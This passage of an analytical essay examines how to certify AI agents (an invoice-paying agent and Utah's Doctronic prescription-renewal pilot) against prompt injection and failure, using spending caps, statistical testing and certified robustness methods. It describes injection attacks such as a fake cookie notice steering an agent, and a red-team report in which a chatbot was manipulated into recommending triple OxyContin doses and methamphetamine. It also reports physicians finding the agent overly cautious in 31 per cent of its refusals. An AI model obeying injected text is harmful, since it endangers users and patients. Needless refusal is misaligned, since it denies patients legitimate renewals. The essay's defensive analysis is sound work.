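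That system also comes with a mathematical guarantee, though of a different sort. For a task of $T$ steps with $m$ possible malicious actions,

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot m \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when it sees no untrusted text, and $\gamma$ measures how well the cleaning removes the attacker's influence. With ten steps, five malicious actions and $\beta+\gamma = 10$, the bound is about 0.002. If an unfamiliar attack reduced $\beta+\gamma$ to 3, the bound would be about 2.5, which would guarantee nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Someone certifying the agent would therefore have to know $\gamma$ for attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a fixed rule about payees does not require.

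### Agents that use a screen

All of these policies rely on tools with clear meanings. A policy can refuse a payment to an unapproved account because the payment tool has a field for the account. Some agents instead use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. A click at a given point may delete a file or log in, depending on what the screen shows, so a policy has little to check.

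Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. Since the planning model can't look at the screen, it has to plan in advance for whatever might appear, including pop-ups and failed clicks. Plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged 52 lines of code and about 4 branches, while plans for computer-use tasks averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches.

They tested the system on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, it kept up to 57 per cent of the undefended agent's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. With a single attempt, the figure was 28 per cent. The CaMeL version multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 1.88. A version based on Fides, which sends the whole history back to the planner at every step, multiplied it by 29.6.

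The design kept attackers from adding steps to a plan, but they could still influence which planned branch the agent took. In one test, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice sent the agent to an attacker's website, because the plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices. Extra checks by other models didn't reliably prevent this. A bank that wants a provable limit on its invoice agent should therefore give it a payment tool with named fields instead of letting it control a mouse.

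### A spending cap, worked through

Suppose the bank allows the invoice agent to pay approved suppliers only, at most $500 at a time and at most $2,000 a day. Let $R$ be the register of approved payees and $s$ the total already paid that day. When the model asks to pay $x$ dollars to payee $p$, the code checks that

$$p \in R, \qquad 0 < x \le 500, \qquad s + x \le 2{,}000$$

If all three conditions hold, the code makes the payment and adds $x$ to $s$. Otherwise it refuses. The total starts each day at zero, and no payment can take it above $2,000, however many requests the model makes. This argument covers all e-mails because it doesn't depend on what they say.

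The worst loss is therefore $2,000 a day, all of it to approved payees. If nobody notices for $D$ days, the loss is at most

$$L \le 2{,}000 \times D$$

or $60,000 over 30 days. A bank that compared payments with purchase orders every evening could catch the fraud after $2,000, provided the comparison exposed it.

The $500 limit does not reduce these maximums, because four payments reach the daily cap. But it forces an attacker to make at least 120 payments to take $60,000, which gives the staff more chances to notice.

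This certainty is inconvenient for the bank, because someone else has to handle every invoice above $500 and any that arrive after the agent has spent the day's $2,000. Raising the cap to $20,000 a day would save a good deal of work, but it would also raise the 30-day maximum to $600,000. Within the cap, an attacker may still get the agent to pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

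### What someone would have to verify

The proof is only a few lines long, but it depends on several assumptions about the bank's systems. A certifier would have to check the enforcement code, the policy, the payee register and the credentials.

The enforcement code has to sit between the agent and the payment system so that no payment can bypass it. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The code also has to count correctly when requests arrive together. If $1,600 of a $2,000 daily cap has been spent, two copies of the agent each request $400, and both checks run before either payment is added, the total will reach $2,400. A cap that resets at midnight allows $2,000 just before and another $2,000 just after, so a certificate promising at most $2,000 in any 24 hours would be false.

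The kind of testing the FDA's 2002 guidance describes works well on code like this. A tester can request $500.00 and $500.01, try an account that isn't on the register, and send a hundred requests at once.

Checking the policy means asking whether its rules cover what the bank is worried about. The code might compare the amount with 500 but ignore the currency, or it might count payments but not refunds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people easily get wrong. It also notes that rules about tools don't cover the text an agent produces. The invoice agent might be unable to pay a fraudster but still write a note that convinces a clerk to pay.

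The agent can propose changes to the payee register. If those changes took effect without a check, anyone could become an approved payee by sending the right e-mail. Ma and colleagues' proof requires that anything the agent writes into a trusted record either come from the platform or pass the same check on its origin. At the bank, an employee could phone the supplier on a number already on file before approving a new account.

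Finally, the agent must not hold any password or key that would let it pay by another route. If it also had a browser logged in to the bank's payment website, the cap would not apply to payments made there. Only the enforcement code should have the credentials, and the certifier would need a complete list of the agent's tools to be sure that the agent has no other way to pay.

Because none of these four things is a language model, the bank could replace the foundation model every month without weakening the proof, whereas an attack success rate measured on the old model might no longer apply. The bank would have to repeat the checks after changing the code, adding a tool or altering how suppliers get onto the register.

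### UpDoc, a cleared device with a fixed protocol

Medicine has a possible precedent in UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA (2025) cleared it in a letter dated 23 December 2025, finding it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. Commentators describe UpDoc as a conversational model around a fixed protocol, and the FDA's documents support most but not all of that description.

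In the protocol, a healthcare provider sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the method of adjustment. Patients report their glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. According to the company's summary, which the FDA published with its letter, UpDoc bases its instructions solely on the provider's protocol. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

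The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also names two separate parts, a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service", and says the software computes insulin instructions from the provider's settings. The FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make specified changes without a new submission as long as each change preserves the "deterministic insulin dosing logic". That condition is close to a certified limit, although the plan also allows the company to change the maximum dose a provider can set.

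Neither document mentions a language model. That detail comes from the company, which, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared the first such device to use patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers from public evidence that a model "probably" holds the conversation and passes structured facts to the protocol. The FDA documents don't describe how the two services are connected, so it's unclear from them whether misleading the agent in conversation could affect anything beyond the data it collects.

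The company submitted software and cybersecurity tests, along with studies of whether patients and providers could use the device safely, but it performed no clinical testing. The FDA's summary doesn't mention prompt injection. UpDoc would be less exposed to it than the invoice agent, since the text UpDoc reads comes mainly from the patient.

The protocol can still give a wrong dose if the conversation supplies a wrong number. If the system recorded a glucose reading of 110 as 210, the patient could take too much insulin even if the calculation was correct. UpDoc limits each adjustment to 20 per cent unless the provider chooses otherwise. This limits the harm from a single error, but repeated errors can compound, since four increases of 20 per cent multiply the dose by $1.2^4$, or about 2.07. Some insulins allow an increase every three days, so a dose could double in under two weeks unless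 it first reached the provider's maximum.

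## The view that the agent's failure rate can be certified

An agent that never breaks its limits can still make mistakes within them. A third view is that someone should measure how often the agent fails and certify that rate, for example as no more than one case in 10,000, along with the test used to measure it.

Medicine routinely relies on measured rates. Doctors use infection tests that miss a known share of cases and prescribe drugs whose side effects appeared at a known rate in trials. Hospitals track how often a surgeon's patients have complications. The FDA's idea of sampling a device's competence follows the same logic. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating safety-critical software at its most demanding safety level.

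An agent's measured failure rate can also be compared with that of people doing the same work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that because human surgeons make mistakes, a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. Similarly, if a bank's clerks misdirect one payment in 2,000, an agent that misdirects one in 10,000 is an improvement, at least when nobody is attacking it.

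### How many clean tests a rate requires

Suppose that every case has the same probability $p$ of failure and that the cases are independent. The probability of getting through $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If a tester sees no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have happened only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

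The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to $-3$. The last column of the table assumes that the invoice agent handles 300 e-mails a day and that the bank uses each one as a test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at 300 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 27 years |

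A developer can shorten these times by running many copies of the agent at once on stored e-mails. Checking the results is harder to speed up, because someone has to decide whether each action was right. If a clinician needs five minutes to review one decision by the prescription agent, reviewing 30,000 decisions takes 2,500 hours. Three million would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of one person's work.

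Reviewers' mistakes weaken the result. If reviewers miss half of all failures, finding none in 30,000 cases supports a bound on the failure rate no tighter than 2 in 10,000.

If the agent fails once in $n$ tests, the upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the bank would need roughly 47,000 tests to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000. The bank could fix the fault and continue the count, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault of unknown size. They see no way to become confident in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without failure. Changing an agent's foundation model would restart the count in the same way.

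An agent can also pass by luck. One that fails once in 10,000 cases on average has a 5 per cent chance of completing a 30,000-case test without a failure. If a company tested ten such versions and reported only the best result, the chance that at least one passed would be 40 per cent. A certifier would therefore need to know about every run, including those the company abandoned.

### What the tests have to resemble

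The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs to be statistically representative of those the program receives in use, which means drawing them from its operational profile. They also treat reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in a new environment from tests in the old one.

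The invoice agent shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 95 per cent of its e-mails are ordinary invoices, which it mishandles once in 100,000 cases, and 5 per cent announce a change of bank details, which it mishandles once in 500. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.05 \times 0.002 \approx 0.00011$$

or about 1.1 in 10,000. If a wave of bank mergers raised the share of such announcements to 20 per cent, the rate would rise to about 4.1 in 10,000, although nobody had touched the agent. The certificate would need to specify the mix of e-mails, and the bank would have to watch for changes in it.

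Independence is easy to lose when developers produce test cases in bulk. A company could take 300 real e-mails and have a language model reword each one 100 times, which makes 30,000 tests. But an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle its rewordings correctly as well. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 tests carry about as much information as 594 independent ones:

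$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{30{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 594$$

The upper bound would then be about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Generalised linear mixed models can measure this kind of uncertainty by treating each test question as one draw from a wider population of questions that vary in difficulty. In a 2026 report, AI 800-3, NIST used them to evaluate 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases this method quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, and none involves an agent acting for a user.

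### Rates too low to test

For some uses, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider aircraft systems that must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester who ran one copy until it failed would expect to wait more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and one failure would give a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

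Finding and repairing faults doesn't avoid this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

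Engineers have also tried to reach very low rates by combining several programs. If three versions each fail once in a million cases, and a vote among them fails only when at least two are wrong together, independence would give a failure rate of about

$$3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

The assumption that failures are independent is the weak point, even without an attacker to exploit it. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For the same reason, a bank that had a second language model check the invoice agent's work shouldn't multiply the two failure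 rates, since an ambiguous invoice could cause both to fail.

A long service record can hide the same weakness. In June 2020, the three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known failure of this kind. By the $3/n$ rule, a failure-free record of that length would have ruled out rates above about 1 in 2.9 million, but a rate below that could still produce one failure.

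These arguments weaken the case for agents less than they might seem to. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can demonstrate a very low hourly failure rate if a system receives inputs rarely and each test is fast. For the same aircraft requirement, with tests that take a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs per second to 1.3 years at one input per day. They add that slower systems usually take longer to process an input, and that someone must also check the answer. The invoice agent handles only a few hundred e-mails a day, and it doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft's controls.

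The bank can also add safeguards so that a modest failure rate is enough. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system around a computer so that nobody has to rely on its software being extremely reliable. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other safeguards as well. If the invoice agent could pay at most $500 at a time and failed once in 10,000 payments, the expected loss from ordinary mistakes would be at most five cents per payment.

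Civil aviation certifiers relied on good development practice and documentation instead of numerical limits on software errors. Littlewood and Strigini quote certification guidance whose drafters considered such limits but decided against them because no available method gave results they could trust. Littlewood and Strigini think good practice and documentation fall far short of the assurance required, and would rather admit that nobody can demonstrate the failure rate.

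### How earlier evidence enters

Testers usually know something about an agent before they test it. For example, they may know how the company builds its agents and how earlier ones performed. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with test results. They start with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate, and update it after the tests.

Littlewood and Strigini show how little a clean record can achieve without a strong prior. If $t_0$ is the time that a program has run without failing, and the assessor brings no other information, the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

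$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t$ equal to $t_0$ gives a probability of one half, so an invoice agent that has run for 100 days without failure has an even chance of running for another 100 without failure. To claim a million failure-free hours with the same confidence after only 1,000 hours of testing, the assessor would need to have expected close to that many before the tests began.

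Assessors find it hard to justify a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian methods ask them for much less, for example a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some very good value $\varepsilon$. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After $n$ clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than a target $p_0$ is at least

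$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}$$

The formula places all the favourable probability at $\varepsilon$, the highest failure rate that counts as good, and the rest just above $p_0$, where a bad agent is most likely to pass.

Suppose the target failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and a very good agent's rate is 1 in 100,000. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure that the agent is very good needs about 8,300 clean tests to become 95 per cent sure that it meets the target. One who starts out 80 per cent sure needs about 17,300, and one who starts out 50 per cent sure needs about 32,700, slightly more than under the simple $3/n$ rule. An assessor who starts out 95 per cent sure needs no tests, so the certificate rests entirely on prior belief.

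The prior therefore needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all $n$ previous projects. With no other information, the expected probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A company whose last eight agents were all very good could therefore claim a 90 per cent probability that the ninth will be too. But showing that each of the eight failed less than once in 100,000 cases would have taken about 300,000 tests per agent without a failure, far more tests than the prior saves. The calculation also assumes that the ninth agent resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. An agent built on a new foundation model might have little in common with its predecessor.

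### Guarantees for every input in a set

The bank can estimate the agent's failure rate on ordinary e-mails by sampling them, but it can't sample attacks that haven't been invented yet. Some methods instead define a set of changes that an attacker might make and prove that no change in the set alters the result. These proofs hold even if the attacker knows the defence, as long as the attacker stays within the set.

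#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing began with image classifiers. Suppose the prescription agent uses one to identify a drug from a photograph of the packet. The software makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original photograph has little effect on the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

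Let $\sigma$ be the amount of noise in each colour value. If the most common answer has probability at least $p_A$ and every other answer has probability at most $p_B$, then the result stays the same for any change smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the colour values. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is about 1.16 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could shift all 150,000 values of a small photograph by 0.003 each without changing the answer. The software has to estimate $p_A$ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a small known chance of error.

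Words have no colour values, but a similar method works by hiding words at random. Imagine a filter that reads 100-word e-mails and decides whether they are suspicious. The software repeatedly picks 10 of the words, shows only those to the filter and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces three words, the probability that a sample contains none of them is

$$\frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 0.727$$

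The replacement can therefore affect at most 27.3 per cent of samples. If the filter classified the original e-mail as suspicious in more than 77.3 per cent of samples, it will still do so in more than half of them after the attack, whichever three words the attacker replaces and whatever the new words are.

No guarantee is possible once the attacker replaces seven of the 100 words, because more than half the samples then contain at least one replacement. This holds even if the filter was right on every sample of the original. A fraudster who writes to the invoice agent chooses all 100 words, so there is no clean original from which to count changes. The same is true of most of what an agent reads, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

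#### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check protects a filter that looks for harmful requests. An attacker may add text to a harmful request to make the filter miss it. The defence erases possible additions in turn and runs the filter on what remains. If the filter flags any version, the software rejects the whole message.

If the attacker added at most 20 words at the end, erasing up to 20 words from the end, one at a time, must at some point leave the original request. The filter would have caught that request, so it catches the disguised one too. The guarantee holds for every addition of up to 20 words, including gibberish that no tester would think of.

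The number of times the filter must run depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 100-word message, erasing up to 20 words from the end takes 21 runs, including one on the unaltered message. Erasing a single block of up to 20 words from anywhere in the message takes 1,811. If the added words can be scattered, the software must try erasing every combination of words, and even a limit of three words requires about 167,000 runs.

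More runs also mean more false alarms, because one mistaken flag is enough to reject a harmless message. If the filter wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about 84 per cent of harmless messages over 1,811 runs each. The versions overlap heavily, so the real figure would be lower, but the bank would need to measure it.

Erase-and-check fits an agent awkwardly because it was designed for harmful text disguised by an addition. In an indirect injection, the original document is usually harmless and the addition does the damage, so erasing the addition leaves nothing for the filter to catch. The method would help if the filter recognised the injection by itself and the attacker had surrounded it with a short disguise. It wouldn't help with an injection that the filter can't recognise, or with a plausible request to pay an invoice.

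#### Separate answers and a vote

A third method suits questions that several documents can answer. The model reads each document separately and gives an answer, and ordinary code counts the answers as votes. A corrupted document can change its own vote but can't influence how the model reads the others.

Suppose that ten documents split 8 to 2 in favour of answer A over answer B. An attacker who corrupts two of the eight turns the vote into 6 to 4, and A still wins. Corrupting a third makes it 5 to 5, and the result then depends on how the code breaks ties. In general, if A has $n_A$ votes and its nearest rival has $n_B$, then A survives $k$ corrupted documents as long as

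$$n_A - k > n_B + k$$

The bank sees the votes only after any attack, but it can also run the calculation backwards. If it observes 8 to 2 in favour of A and knows that at most two documents are corrupt, the vote without corruption must have favoured A by at least 6 to 4.

It is hard to know that at most two documents are corrupt. A fraudster can send ten e-mails as easily as one, so the bank should count independent sources rather than documents. It must also control which documents enter the vote, or an attacker could crowd out the honest ones. Many tasks don't allow a vote because the information has only one source. The amount of an invoice, for example, usually appears only on that invoice.

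A majority vote can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the records. The prescription agent might find eight records giving a patient's dose as 5 milligrams and two giving it as 10, because the doctor doubled the dose last month. The vote would favour the old dose, and the guarantee would keep attackers from changing that wrong result.

### From a single answer to an agent with tools

All three methods protect a single answer, but an agent takes a series of actions, and each affects what it reads next. An injection that changes one search can bring in ten attacker-written documents, which would then be the majority in the next vote. Tool calls are also harder to count than short answers, because two payment requests might differ only in a reference number. Separate reading works best when the system restricts each answer, as in the map-reduce design.

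The bound that Kim and colleagues prove for their text-cleaning system does cover a sequence of tool calls. It assumes two margins, both measured in log-probability, by which the action the user wants, $Y^*$, beats a malicious one, $Y$. The model's own preference supplies at least $\beta$, and whatever untrusted text remains after cleaning adds at least $\gamma$. Together they give

$$\log P(Y^*) - \log P(Y) \ge \beta + \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(Y) \le e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

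Summing over the malicious actions and over all the steps produces the bound on the whole task.

In randomised smoothing, the developer chooses the amount of noise and can measure the majority for each input. Here, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are worst-case values, so a tester who ran 30,000 cases could estimate how often the margins are large, but not how small they can get.

Kim and colleagues count malicious actions by which tool is called, but the invoice agent would use the same tool for a fraudulent payment as for a genuine one. If the theorem treated payments to different accounts as different actions, the assumption about $\beta$ would often fail. With the e-mail removed, the model may lack the payee or the amount, and so have no basis for choosing the right payment. The assumption is more plausible when the user's request determines the action, as when an employee asks for a summary of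 the inbox and the malicious action is a payment.

### NIST's draft on testing AI systems

Certifying a failure rate requires a test that other people can examine and repeat. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published on 7 August 2026, describes how to design one for agents as well as simpler models. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation uses the framework to build an assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, from "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

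Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes four stages of the work. The organisation first sets out its objectives and organises the evaluation around them. Second, it defines and builds the tests. Third, it runs them and measures the results. Finally, it interprets the results and questions what they mean. A clinic with the prescription agent might begin by asking how often the agent renews a drug that a doctor has stopped. It could then build test cases from old records, run them, and ask whether the patients in those records resemble the ones it treats now.

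The draft doesn't include a standard set of tests that every system must pass, so a company couldn't use it to claim that its agent had passed. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, approves of this because, in his experience, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. NIST itself warns that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. It recommends combining several methods and testing under real conditions.

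That flexibility is a drawback for anyone who wants to certify a failure rate. Two companies could both follow the framework and report a rate of 1 in 10,000, even if one had tested routine invoices and the other had tested changes of bank details. A buyer would have to study both tests to compare the figures. The terms are also unsettled. NIST asked for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification, in a comment period that closed on 6 October 2026.

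Other guidance leaves similar gaps. In July 2025, NIST outlined a proposed international standard on the same subject, but didn't expect it to prescribe particular methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a separate draft, AI 800-2, and says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published a best-practice document in July that excludes both adversarial testing and evaluations of agents. The document explains that agents raise further questions, such as how to design the software around the model and the isolated test environment, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other sources.

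NIST has started to supply some of what a repeatable test would need. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service that tests models on data their developers never see. Its first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety, not agents that handle money or medicines. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. Testers could use its terms to state which kinds of attack they tried, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate for agents.

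## The view that agents should be authorised provisionally and monitored

A fourth view is that a regulator should let an agent do one narrow task under close supervision, then widen or withdraw the permission depending on what happens. Hospitals train doctors in much the same way. On this view, a regulator who waits for complete evidence will never authorise an agent, because some evidence exists only after the agent goes into use, such as what patients try once a persuasive message can get them medicine.

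An agent with narrow authority can do less harm while its failure rate is still uncertain. Suppose a company has run only enough tests to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. An agent that failed at that rate would get about 10,000 of its first million prescription renewals wrong. If it served only 250 patients, with one renewal each, it would get two or three wrong, and a physician could review all 250 before any reached a pharmacy.

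Supporters also point out that delaying release to gather more evidence does harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites estimates that about 125,000 US deaths a year are linked to patients not taking prescribed medicine, and that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Faster prescription renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

All this depends on somebody noticing when the agent fails, and stopping it before the damage grows.

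### The FDA's question

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at authorisation if it relied more on monitoring the device once it is in use. Innolitics, which had asked an FDA advisory committee for this tradeoff, thinks the idea could have more impact than anything else in the paper.

According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a company could monitor a device by repeating its benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of cases, or watching for drift, a gradual change in how the device performs. The FDA also asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies.

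Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but in her experience they don't always do it. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, thinks the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". A company that has to report its own failures has little reason to look hard for them. Provisional authorisation therefore makes sense only if monitoring is a condition of it and someone other than the company can check the monitoring.

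The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. Companies in its TEMPO pilot are exempt from the usual premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has gone further by letting Doctronic's agent renew prescriptions under an agreement with the state's AI office. A 2024 law allows such agreements if the agency that regulates the industry also signs. The AI office signed this one in October 2025, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. It announced the agreement on 6 January 2026, about a month after the service started.

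After a patient proves their identity, the chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the chatbot must screen for new side effects, drug interactions and allergies, and ask whether the medicine still works. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

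The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Clinical experts in Utah recommended removing more drugs before the launch, and their recommendations were taken into account in the final list.

The pilot has three phases, each with less supervision than the one before:

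| Phase | What a physician checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Renewals that the agent has already issued; Doctronic plans to check 10 per cent | Soon afterwards |
| 3 | A random sample | Afterwards |

Accounts differ on how long the first phase lasts. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary that regards the safeguards as meaningful, says physicians review the first 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says they review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Observing 250 cases without a failure rules out failure rates above about 1.2 per cent. On the first account, that limit would apply to all the drugs combined, and a drug that few patients take might have appeared in very few of the cases.

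Doctronic must include randomly chosen case excerpts in its monthly reports and tell the state about complaints and any harm it learns of. It can't depart from the plan it submitted unless the Office's director agrees in writing.

### The first five months

The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time.

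That test was lenient because a single approval was enough. Both physicians also judged each case on information that the agent had gathered, so their agreement is weak evidence that the agent asked everything it should have. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

The first physician hesitated over about 6.5 per cent of all requests (9 per cent of the 72 per cent). Those renewals waited for an answer in phase 1, but in phase 2 the pharmacy would already have received them. The consequences might still be mild, since Doctronic rated none of its disagreements with physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the state's account of the first three months.

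Physicians judged the agent "overly cautious" in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the tuned agent would differ slightly from the one the physicians reviewed.

### The red-team report

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, got Doctronic's public chatbot to repeat vaccine conspiracy theories, triple the usual dose of the painkiller OxyContin and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. Mindgard did not test the system that renews prescriptions in Utah, and Axios reports no prescription resulting from the attacks.

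Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, replied that the chatbot can't alter the code that handles prescriptions or prescribe a drug that isn't on the list, even if someone persuades it to say that it will. He added that the company excludes controlled substances whatever appears in a conversation. If he is right, ordinary code enforces the most important limit, and manipulating the chatbot doesn't affect it. Confirming this would require inspecting that code, because testing the public chatbot can't show whether he is right.

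A patient who wanted to keep taking a blood thinner on the list could hide signs of bleeding, and no fixed rule would detect them. Axios also reports that a malicious user could influence the system's medical summaries. A physician who read only the summary might then approve a renewal based on false information.

Utah's AI office said that Mindgard's findings did not reflect the pilot system. But in its own assessment, the office vouched for the guardrails only with "typical users", and attackers have little reason to target the agent until it works alone.

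Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws were still there, and the company's support system closed the ticket again within two days. This matters for a scheme that relies on learning after release, because the warning arrived and for a while nobody seems to have acted on it.

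### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot itself. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. In their view, each refill requires a new clinical decision because the patient's health and other medicines may have changed.

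The state refused the next day. It argued that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care, and that the Office could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a fair answer for phase 1, but the state can't give it in phase 2, when renewals go out before a physician sees them.

KSL reported in July that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's only publication at the time compared its diagnoses with those of doctors in 500 telehealth consultations and found that they matched in 80 per cent. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe.

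In May, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also wanted the agent to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before renewing certain blood thinners, and to refer patients to a physician if they answered yes to any of these questions. These corrections are sensible, and being able to make them quickly is an advantage of provisional authorisation. But they came from concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public, not from the monitoring data. Those experts could have raised the same concerns before the launch if anyone had asked them.

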